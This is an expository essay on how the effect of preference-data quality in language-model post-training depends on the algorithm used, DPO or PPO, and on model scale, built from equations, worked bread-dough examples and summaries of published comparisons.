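# Why the effect of preference-data quality depends on the training algorithm and on model size

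## What do data quality, training algorithm and model scale mean here?

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, explains that the resulting base model continues a text instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it further. One of the later stages uses preference data, in which a person or another model has marked the better of two responses to each prompt. This further training can outweigh a large difference in size. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned on demonstrations and preferences to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

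What makes preference data good may depend on the training algorithm and the size of the model. The two best-known algorithms, PPO and DPO, use the same pair of responses differently, and a pair that improves a small model may do little for a large one. Testing this requires clear definitions, because "quality" covers at least six properties of a dataset and "scale" at least four quantities.

### One preference pair on its way through training

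For example, a prompt might be "Why does bread dough rise?" One response is that yeast ferments sugars and gives off carbon dioxide, which the dough traps. The other is that flour swells as it soaks up water. A judge marks the yeast answer as better. In the usual notation, the prompt is $x$, the chosen response is $y_c$ and the rejected response is $y_r$.

Before training on the pair, the base model goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate given responses token by token. Ouyang and colleagues had demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts at this stage. SFT could train on the yeast answer but has no way to use the rejected one. One copy of the SFT model then becomes the policy, the model that preference training will change. Another copy stays frozen as the reference model, and a penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from it.

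On the older route the pair next goes into a reward model. This is usually the SFT model with a new last layer, so that it returns a single number for a prompt and a response. Training rests on the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which assumes that the probability of a judge preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

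$$\mathcal{L}_R(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(R_\psi(x,y_c)-R_\psi(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

$R_\psi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\psi$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. $D$ is the preference dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over its pairs, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the yeast answer scores 1.2 and the flour answer scores 0.2. The difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Adding ten points to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, because both depend only on the difference between the scores.

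Now the policy itself can train. It should earn high scores without drifting far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R_\psi(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The policy is $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it writes response $y$ to prompt $x$. A dot in place of $y$ stands for all possible responses together. $D_\pi$ is a collection of prompts, which need no labels and can differ from those in the preference pairs. $y\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the policy writes the response that the reward model scores. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses.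 It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is included because a reward model is reliable only for responses that resemble those it was trained on.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for pursuing this goal. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The policy writes a response, and the reward model scores the complete response. PPO adds this score at the last token and subtracts a share of the penalty at every token. Another network, the value model, estimates how much more reward an unfinished response will receive. PPO makes tokens more probable if they led to more reward than estimated, and it limits how much a single update can change the policy. This stage does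 not use the yeast answer or the flour answer, so they can affect it only through the reward model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves the reward model out. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution for any reward function $R$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

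The best policy $\pi^*$ takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies them by a factor that grows with the reward; $Z(x)$ rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive. But the equation can also run backwards and give the reward in terms of the policy: $R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the reward-model loss contains only their difference, so the term drops out. With the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, what remains is

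$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ serves as the reward score, so the policy is its own reward model. At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and each pair has the same loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss then falls as the policy comes to favour the yeast answer over the flour answer more strongly than the reference model does. A variant, length-normalized DPO, divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its response. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used this variant to train their models in *Tülu 3*.

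PPO and DPO optimize the same objective in theory, but DPO trains on the stored response pairs, while PPO trains on new responses scored by a reward model fitted to those pairs.

Open pipelines of 2025 and 2026 often combine the methods. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model family, describes SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program rather than a learned reward model checks the answer, for example to a mathematics problem. *WildTrace* (2026) calls the combination of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning typical. Preference data are therefore used mostly in the DPO stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that this stage used roughly 200,000 pairs for the reasoning version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and 260,000 for the ordinary assistant. Reward models are still used where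 no program can check the answer. For such open-ended prompts, *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses reinforcement learning against a public reward model instead of DPO, so that the policy is trained on its own responses. Its algorithm, GRPO, is related to PPO but has no value model and instead compares several responses to the same prompt.

### Six properties that share the name "quality"

The bread pair can be good or bad data in several ways, and they do not imply one another.

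| Property | What it means | When the bread example would lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | The response with the "better" mark is in fact better | The judge picked the flour answer |
| Good chosen responses | The chosen response is good by an absolute standard | Both answers are wrong, the chosen one slightly less so |
| Large quality gap | The chosen response is much better than the rejected one | Both answers explain yeast, and one has a clumsy sentence |
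| Varied prompts | The dataset covers many tasks and subjects | All the other prompts are about baking too |
| On-policy responses | The model in training wrote the responses | Some other model wrote them |
| Number of pairs | The dataset is large | It holds a few hundred pairs |

The people who labeled data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so for a good share of pairs, whether a label is correct depends on whose judgment one uses as the standard.

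Some of the properties tend to occur together. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that part of the Olmo 3 preference data consists of 125,000 pairs in which the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The pairs were labelled by model size, and nobody judged them individually. This tends to produce a large quality gap, good chosen responses and mostly correct labels. If a model improves on such data, we can't tell from the improvement alone which of the three was responsible.

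The number of preference pairs in a dataset is also easy to confuse with their variety. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 heavily overlapping pairs per prompt. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt together instead.

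Ivison and colleagues tried to separate the effects of two aspects of data quality. From UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs in which GPT-4 had rated responses from many different models, they built three subsets of 10,000 prompts with responses from the strongest, middling and weakest models. Training on these subsets gave average benchmark scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. Scores varied more, from 56.7 to 58.9, across subsets whose prompts came from different sources. The researchers concluded that the choice of prompts and the decision about which response wins mattered more than the strength of the models that wrote the responses. The evidence on model strength is fairly clean because the three subsets were the same size. The evidence on prompts is weaker because those subsets ranged from 811 pairs to almost 21,000, and the smallest also had the lowest score.

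Whether data are on-policy is a special case, because this aspect of data quality can be judged only relative to the model that will train on the data. Responses generated by one SFT model are on-policy for that model and off-policy for any other. Once training begins to change the model, they become slightly off-policy for it too.

### Four quantities that share the name "scale"

When most people ask whether a finding "scales", they mean with policy size. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all with 6-billion-parameter reward models, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. Their largest policy therefore learned from a reward model about a thirtieth of its size, and their comparison across policy sizes doesn't show the effect of reward model size. Ivison and colleagues varied reward model size instead, using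 reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters with a 13-billion-parameter policy.

People often use the size of the models that wrote the responses as shorthand for their strength, but size is not a very good measure of it. In the UltraFeedback ratings that Ivison and colleagues list, llama-2-7b-chat averages 3.39 and falcon-40b-instruct averages only 2.57, despite having more than five times as many parameters.

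Dataset size is the number of preference pairs. It makes sense to treat it as scale when an experimenter adds more pairs of the same kind and changes nothing else. Comparisons of public datasets rarely meet that condition. The fourteen datasets that Ivison and colleagues compared range from about 7,000 to 500,000 pairs, but they also differ in who wrote the responses, who judged them and what the prompts were about.

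A claim such as "larger models need better data" could be about the policy or the reward model, and about any of the six properties. It may be true in some of these cases and false in others.

### Interaction and rank reversal

Suppose a laboratory trains four models, one for each combination of dataset (A or B) and algorithm (DPO or PPO), and gets a benchmark score for each. The numbers in the two tables below are invented.

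| | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 60 | 61 |
| Dataset B | 54 | 59 |
| Advantage of A | +6 | +2 |

Dataset A is better under both algorithms, but its advantage is 6 points under DPO and only 2 under PPO. The difference between those two advantages, 4 points, is the interaction: the amount by which the effect of one factor changes when the other factor changes. In symbols, with $S$ for a score,

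$$I=(S_{A,\mathrm{DPO}}-S_{B,\mathrm{DPO}})-(S_{A,\mathrm{PPO}}-S_{B,\mathrm{PPO}})$$

If $I$ is zero, the choice of data and the choice of algorithm simply add up, and each can be made without regard to the other. Now a different outcome:

| | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 58 | 59 |
| Dataset B | 55 | 62 |
| Advantage of A | +3 | −3 |

The interaction is 6 points, and this time it produces a rank reversal, because dataset A gives the better result under DPO and dataset B does under PPO. PPO still beats DPO on both datasets, so the ranking of the datasets can reverse while the ranking of the algorithms stays the same. The same tables work with a small and a large model in place of the two algorithms.

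Many laboratories would like to compare datasets with DPO, which takes less compute, and then train the final model with PPO. Given the results in the first table, they would pick the right dataset but overestimate how much it would help, whereas in the second they would pick the wrong one and lose 3 points.

A change in the size of a dataset's advantage is also harder to interpret than a reversal. PPO may have brought both models close to the benchmark's maximum score, which would shrink the gap between the datasets for reasons that have little to do with how PPO uses data. This ceiling effect could even eliminate the gap, but it could not make the worse dataset come out ahead.

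Noise is a problem for both. If each score has an independent random error of typical size $s$, the difference between two scores has an error of about $1.4s$, and an interaction, which combines four scores, has an error of $2s$. The size of $s$ depends on the setup. Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT with different random seeds and found average scores between 59.8 and 60.1 in five runs of their 8-billion-parameter model, but between 70.0 and 72.6 in three runs of their 70-billion-parameter model. The spread for preference training may be smaller or larger. If it is similar to that of the 70-billion-parameter model, an interaction of 2 or 3 points from single runs could easily be due to chance.

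## Why would the same preference data act differently under DPO and PPO?

In theory, DPO and PPO can turn the same preference data into exactly the same policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions for this. The dataset must hold unlimited pairs that follow the Bradley-Terry model and cover every response the reference model might write. The reward model must be able to represent the true reward, meaning the scores behind the judges' choices, and the policy must be able to represent the best policy for that reward. The paper also assumes that training finds the exact optimum, so "PPO" in its results stands for any method that fully maximizes the reward model's score minus the penalty.

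The result follows from the derivation of DPO, in which the policy serves as its own reward model. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this rules out no reward function, provided the policy can take any form. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that this condition treats the policy as a table with an independently adjustable entry for every response to every prompt. A language model instead has a limited number of weights, which all responses share.

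Real datasets are also finite and cover very few of the possible responses. When any of the conditions fails, the result depends on how the algorithm uses the stored pairs to train a new policy.

### How a stored pair changes the policy

For DPO, the gradient of the loss shows this directly. Write $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ for the policy's implicit reward, and $m=\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)$ for the margin by which it favours the chosen response. The loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$, which equals $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the policy's own log-probabilities change with $\theta$. The chain rule gives

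$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Because training moves against the gradient, each pair pushes up the probability of the chosen text and pushes down that of the rejected text, exactly as written in the dataset. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets the strength of the push. It is 0.5 at the first step, 0.12 once the policy favours the chosen response by a margin of 2, and 0.88 if the policy favours the rejected one by 2. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. The formula accounts for how the policy ranks the two responses but has no term for how good the chosen one is.

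PPO's update is more complicated, but the simpler algorithm REINFORCE has the same core. In the notation used here, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, give its direction as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_\pi,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\bar R_\psi(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

Here $\bar R_\psi$ is the reward model's normalized score, so a below-average response gets a negative value and training lowers its probability. The policy has just generated the response $y$, and the yeast and flour answers affect the formula only through the reward model's weights $\psi$.

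### What this implies for flawed data

Suppose the judge picked the flour answer by mistake. DPO then raises the probability of that answer, and pushes hardest when the policy ranks the two answers correctly, because the wrong label makes that ranking count as an error. PPO's reward model has the same kind of loss, so the bad label affects it in the same way. But the policy then trains on the reward model's scores for many new answers about bread, and most of those scores will still favour yeast if correctly labelled pairs on similar questions outnumber the bad one. Scattered mistakes should therefore do less harm under PPO, while systematic ones, such as a judge's constant preference for longer answers, should affect both methods.

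The evidence is partial. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, made a DPO-trained model safer by removing pairs in which both responses had the same safety label. Such pairs may be noisy or controversial without being mislabelled, and the researchers did not test PPO on the filtered data.

If both responses in a pair are mediocre, DPO raises the probability of a mediocre answer. A reward model can still learn from that pair which features make an answer better, and PPO can then reward new answers that have more of those features than either original. DPO should therefore depend more than PPO on the absolute quality of the chosen responses. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this idea in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss instead of a logistic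 one. They replaced the stored responses with pairs written by a much stronger policy. Training on these pairs improved the SFT model only slightly and gave no better results than the original data. The problem with the stored responses was evidently not just a lack of quality, though the experiment doesn't show whether very poor chosen responses would do damage.

Off-policy text causes problems for both DPO and PPO. DPO adjusts the probability of passages that the policy might almost never write, so any effect on the policy's usual answers is indirect, through shared weights. PPO trains on the policy's usual answers, but the reward model must score text that differs from its training pairs. Tang and colleagues found evidence for both problems. Offline training improved when the responses came from a model close to the starting policy, and their preference model, which served as the reward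 model, became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original dataset.

A narrow range of prompts should hurt DPO more, because DPO can train only on prompts that come with a labelled pair, while PPO can use any prompt. Xu and colleagues mention this as an advantage of PPO but did not test it separately. It helps only if the reward model gives sensible scores on topics outside its training data, such as answers about tax law when it was trained on questions about baking.

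### A response that the data never mention

Xu and colleagues also constructed an example of how missing coverage can make DPO and PPO behave differently. It has one prompt with three possible responses. The reference model writes the first two equally often and never writes the third. The dataset is a single pair, in which the first response is preferred to the second.

| | First response | Second response | Third response |
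|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimizes DPO's loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two reference probabilities in DPO's loss are equal and cancel out, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\log\!\left(1+\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2)}{\pi_\theta(y_1)}\Big)^{\beta}\right)$$

This loss is zero whenever the second response has probability zero and the first doesn't. The policies in the last two rows both have zero loss, although the first of them nearly always gives an answer that nobody has judged. PPO can't reach that policy, because in the closed-form solution a response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward. The reward model's loss keeps falling as the gap between the other two responses' scores widens, so all the probability goes to the first response.

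More generally, Xu and colleagues proved that every policy PPO can reach with a reward model that fits the data perfectly also minimizes DPO's loss, but that DPO has other solutions PPO can't reach. So DPO is still exposed to the errors of a reward model, even though it doesn't have one. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes the extra solutions. If a policy minimizes the loss, it still does after the probabilities of all responses in the dataset are multiplied by the same factor below 1 (0.1 in the example) and the leftover probability is spread over the other responses in any way.

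The zero in the first row is unrealistic, because a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability. Suppose the reference model writes the third response once in a million times and $\beta$ is 0.1. The closed-form solution shows that PPO would also end up with a 0.1 to 0.9 split between the first and third responses if the reward model scored the third about 1.5 points higher. The one pair in the dataset contains no information about the third response, so its score is a guess. PPO's penalty helps by raising the reward score the third response needs to produce this bad outcome, but it doesn't rule the outcome out.

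A policy can also minimize the loss without being one that training would find. If each of the three responses had its own adjustable weight, DPO's gradient would raise the first weight, lower the second and leave the third unchanged. Training that started from the reference model would then approach the same policy as PPO. Kim and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a simplified analysis, in which a gradient step doesn't change the probability of a response that is missing from the data. For training to reach the harmful solution, responses must share weights, so that an update to one also affects another.

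In language models, different responses share weights, so training on one pair can also change the probabilities of other responses. When Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair, the chosen response became more probable, the rejected one became less probable, and the probabilities of most other responses hardly changed. But a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more probable. When they took a step on many pairs at once, many of the chosen responses became less probable. In a test by Xu and colleagues with small neural networks, eight prompts and eight responses, DPO moved probability to responses that the preference data did not cover, raising the probability of one from 0.11 to 0.23.

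Tang and colleagues found that the chosen responses in their datasets also became less probable over full training runs, most clearly in the offline ones. This is compatible with the gradient because the loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. If the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 5 and that of the rejected one falls by 8, the loss improves as much as if the chosen one had risen by 3 and the rejected one had not changed. Since probabilities add up to one, other text must have become more probable.

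Chosen responses don't always lose probability, though. Tajwar and colleagues found that they lost probability when a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on pairs from AlpacaFarm, but gained it when the 7-billion-parameter Mistral trained on UltraFeedback. They suggest that the responses in UltraFeedback pairs, which often come from two models of different ability, differ more in meaning, and that a larger model can tell them apart. Their comparison changed the model and the data together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Still, the results suggest that Xu and colleagues' third response is an extreme case of a real effect, whose size depends on the pairs and the model.

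### When a model can't represent the reward

DPO training can make a policy worse even when the preference data have full coverage. Gopalan and colleagues constructed an example in which this happens despite unlimited, correctly generated preferences over responses that all start out equally probable.

Their three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single weight $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta=0$, where each response has probability one third and the average reward is 1. Because the policy has only this one weight, making the first response more probable always makes the second, which is the best, less probable.

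Now suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first has a true advantage of 1 point, and the policy's implicit reward gives it an advantage of $\beta\theta$. DPO makes the two match by setting $\theta=1/\beta$. With $\beta=2$, the probabilities become 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31. The best response loses almost half its probability, and the average reward drops to 0.88. A reward model without this restriction learns all three rewards correctly from the same data, because even the rare comparisons are unlimited in number. Maximizing its score minus the penalty moves $\theta$ the other way, to about −0.33, and raises the average reward to about 1.13.

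Had most comparisons been between the first two responses, DPO would have moved in the right direction too. The general result is that DPO picks, from the set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions that the policy can represent, the one with the smallest weighted error:

$$\hat r_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\|\,p_r(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)$$

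The weight $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times the dataset compares responses $y$ and $y'$ to prompt $x$. The true probability that a judge prefers $y$ is $p^*$, the probability implied by reward function $r$ is $p_r$, and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between $p^*$ and $p_r$. If the true reward is in $\mathcal{R}$, every error can be zero, so the weights don't matter. Otherwise DPO will have some errors, and they will fall where comparisons are rare. How often the dataset compares each kind of response can then determine whether DPO helps or harms, but it doesn't affect PPO with an accurate reward model.

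A policy with one weight is much simpler than a language model with billions. Even billions of weights are few compared with the number of possible responses, but we can't tell from that how large the effect is. Gopalan and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. Their modified algorithm, AuxDPO, gives each response in the dataset an extra adjustable number, which can absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't represent. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects. Before this training, the model answered 25.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. AuxDPO's improvement over DPO is large, but the extra numbers might help for some other reason, and the experiment didn't include PPO.

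Shi and colleagues extended this kind of analysis to reward models that are also limited. They judged each policy by its true reward minus the usual penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | DPO and PPO are equal | DPO is at least as good, and better in some cases |
| **Policy cannot** | PPO is at least as good, and better in some cases | Either can be better |

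When the policy is limited but the reward model is capable, PPO finds the best available policy, while DPO may settle on a worse one, as in the one-weight example. When the reward model is limited but the policy is capable, PPO optimizes inaccurate scores, while DPO avoids this problem because it has no separate reward model. If both models are limited in exactly the same way, the two algorithms perform equally well. If their limits differ, the outcome depends on which algorithm estimates the reward better.

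These results assume unlimited pairs generated by the reference model, so they don't directly cover a public dataset with responses from a dozen other models. They also concern what a model can represent rather than errors in the labels. A systematic labelling error gives both algorithms the wrong target, and the table gives no reason to prefer either one in that case.

Shi and colleagues think the policy's task is usually harder than the reward model's. A reward model reads a finished answer and returns one number. Under DPO the policy must spread that number over the individual tokens, so the probability of opening with "Yeast" must already reflect how good the reference model's likely continuations are. A policy may therefore reach the limits of its capacity sooner than a reward model of the same size. But reward models are often much smaller than policies, as with the 6-billion-parameter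 ones of Ouyang and colleagues, and a smaller model tends to reach its limits sooner.

DPO may also need more data than a reward model does. Shi and colleagues analysed a task with two-token responses in which the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ pairs, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to $k\log d/n$, whereas DPO's shrinks in proportion to $d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, $k\log d$ is about 69, compared with 1,000 for $d$, ignoring constant factors. However, the faster rate requires an estimator that limits how many features the reward model may use, and the standard reward-model loss has no such limit. For a version of the estimator that is practical to compute, the guaranteed error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

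Their experiments are consistent with this. They used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and a safety dataset cut to between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs. An ordinary reward model recovered the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, especially when there were few pairs. To test the table's predictions, they froze half the policy's layers in one comparison and most of the reward model in another, and the better-performing method changed as predicted. The runs used one small model and three random seeds, and the DPO was the online kind, which generates new responses during training.

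### Online DPO as a middle case

Most of the differences so far arise both because DPO uses a different update from PPO and because it trains on stored text. Tang and colleagues separated these causes by using the IPO loss for both an offline and an online policy. The offline policy trained on stored pairs. The online policy trained on pairs it had just written, labelled by a preference model trained on the same stored pairs. The policies and the preference model had 770 million parameters each, and an 11-billion-parameter model supplied the original labels and judged the results.

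On all four datasets, the online policy generally won more comparisons than the offline one at the same distance from the SFT model, even though the researchers tuned the settings only for the offline runs. So the same preference data can give different results under the same loss, depending on where the training responses come from.

The online policy seems to benefit from seeing each response at about the time when it would write something similar, rather than simply from seeing a wider range of text. Tang and colleagues tested the effect of the wider range by saving every pair from the online run, shuffling them and training an offline policy on the result. This policy did little better than one trained offline in the ordinary way, except on one dataset of chatbot comparisons, where it came close to the online policy. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online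 run by construction, and a small amount of shuffling did no harm.

The offline policies ranked 60 to 70% of the stored pairs correctly and the online policies slightly under half, yet the online policies wrote better answers. A low DPO loss on a dataset is therefore weak evidence that the data have improved what the model writes. Using larger policies did not eliminate the gap between online and offline training.

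Tajwar and colleagues studied when fresh responses help training. In one of their artificial tasks, the best response was the shortest, far from what the reference model usually wrote. In another, the best response had the average length of those in the dataset, about 203 tokens. PPO benefited from frequent new samples in the first task but hardly at all in the second. Stored responses may therefore work nearly as well as fresh ones when the reference model already produces good answers often.

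In online DPO, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the policy trains with the DPO loss on pairs of higher- and lower-ranked responses. The cycle then repeats with new responses. Iterative DPO does the same in a few large rounds. In both methods, the original preference pairs affect the policy only through the reward model, as they do under PPO. A wrong label therefore no longer directly raises the probability of a particular response in the dataset, and prompts without preference labels can also be used for training.

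Sampling pairs from the starting policy would also fix the one-weight example. All three responses would be compared equally often, and DPO would then move $\theta$ in the right direction. In Tajwar and colleagues' shortest-response task, online DPO beat both offline DPO and PPO, although they caution that it won't always beat PPO. In Xu and colleagues' safety experiments, iterative DPO caught up with PPO on safety but remained less helpful.

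Shi and colleagues showed that, in theory, online DPO's objective comes close to PPO's when pairs are sampled suitably, but the approximation gets worse as rewards grow larger. If the reward model is accurate but the policy model can't represent the optimal policy, online DPO can remain worse than PPO even with that sampling method. If the reward model and the policy have the same limits, online DPO can do better than both PPO and offline DPO. This is because online DPO fits the reward on responses the policy currently generates, while PPO's reward model was fitted once, to the original pairs.

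## What happens when DPO and PPO are trained on the same datasets?

If DPO passes flaws in its stored pairs on to the policy more directly than PPO does, a poor dataset should harm DPO's results more than PPO's. To test this, researchers have to train the same starting model with each algorithm on the same pairs and repeat the comparison with several datasets. Ivison and colleagues did this in 2024 with five public datasets.

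### The matched comparison

Training started from the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2. UltraFeedback and Nectar are synthetic datasets. HH-RLHF contains human comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, StackExchange comes from a question-and-answer website, and in Chatbot Arena volunteers compare the replies of different chatbots. The researchers cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback, while Chatbot Arena had only 20,465. For PPO, they trained a reward model on each dataset and used only prompts from that dataset. PPO therefore had no labels or prompts beyond those available to DPO, but it trained on new responses.

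Eleven benchmarks, grouped into six categories, measured the results. The overall average gives each category equal weight. The SFT model scored 56.8.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | PPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |

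The datasets rank in the same order under DPO and PPO. The best and worst differ by 6.3 points under both algorithms, so the interaction for that pair (the change in the gap when the algorithm changes) is zero. The largest interaction for any pair is 1.1 points. Switching from DPO to PPO raises scores by 0.7 points on average, about a ninth of the gap between the best and worst datasets.

Ivison and colleagues report that PPO's average advantage is statistically significant (p < 0.05 in a two-tailed paired t-test). The five differences in the table are consistent with this. Their mean is 0.68 and their standard error is 0.23, which gives t = 3.0 and p of about 0.04. But this test only covers PPO's average advantage across datasets. Testing whether the advantage depends on the dataset requires an estimate of the noise between runs. The only indication of that noise in the paper is that the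 same PPO setup on UltraFeedback scores 62.2 in one table and 61.7 in another. If a difference of 0.5 between identical setups is typical, an estimated interaction would typically be off by about 0.7, so an interaction of 1.1 would be only weak evidence that PPO's advantage depends on the dataset.

### Larger differences inside the categories

PPO and DPO differ much more in some categories than in the overall averages. The next table gives PPO's score minus DPO's for five of the six categories. It omits factuality, where the scores never differ by more than 0.7.

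| Dataset | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| HH-RLHF | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 |

On Nectar, PPO scores only 0.3 points higher than DPO overall, because a large loss in truthfulness nearly cancels its large gains in reasoning and coding. Models trained with DPO on Nectar and UltraFeedback score almost the same on truthfulness (68.1 and 69.3), but with PPO the scores are 11.4 points apart. This 10.2-point interaction between dataset and algorithm is far larger than any in the overall averages.

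Training on Chatbot Arena data made the policy much less safe under both algorithms. The SFT model's safety score of 91.8 fell to 67.3 under DPO and to 79.4 under PPO. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers. If so, the labels have a systematic bias, which should mislead a reward model as well as DPO, although PPO's score fell only about half as much. The paper lists safety among PPO's main strengths, with an average advantage of 2.3 points, but that advantage comes entirely from this dataset. On the other four, the two algorithms were within 0.7 points of each other, and DPO was slightly safer on three.

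The coding results best support the claim that the same data can help under PPO and do harm under DPO. The SFT model scored 45.1 on coding. Training on HH-RLHF, StackExchange and Nectar with DPO lowered this to 44.2, 42.4 and 39.0 respectively, whereas PPO raised it on all five datasets, to between 45.6 and 47.7. For reasoning, Nectar was the worst of the five datasets under DPO but the second best under PPO. For truthfulness, Chatbot Arena helped under DPO, raising the score from 56.6 to 58.5, but did harm under PPO, lowering it to 55.8.

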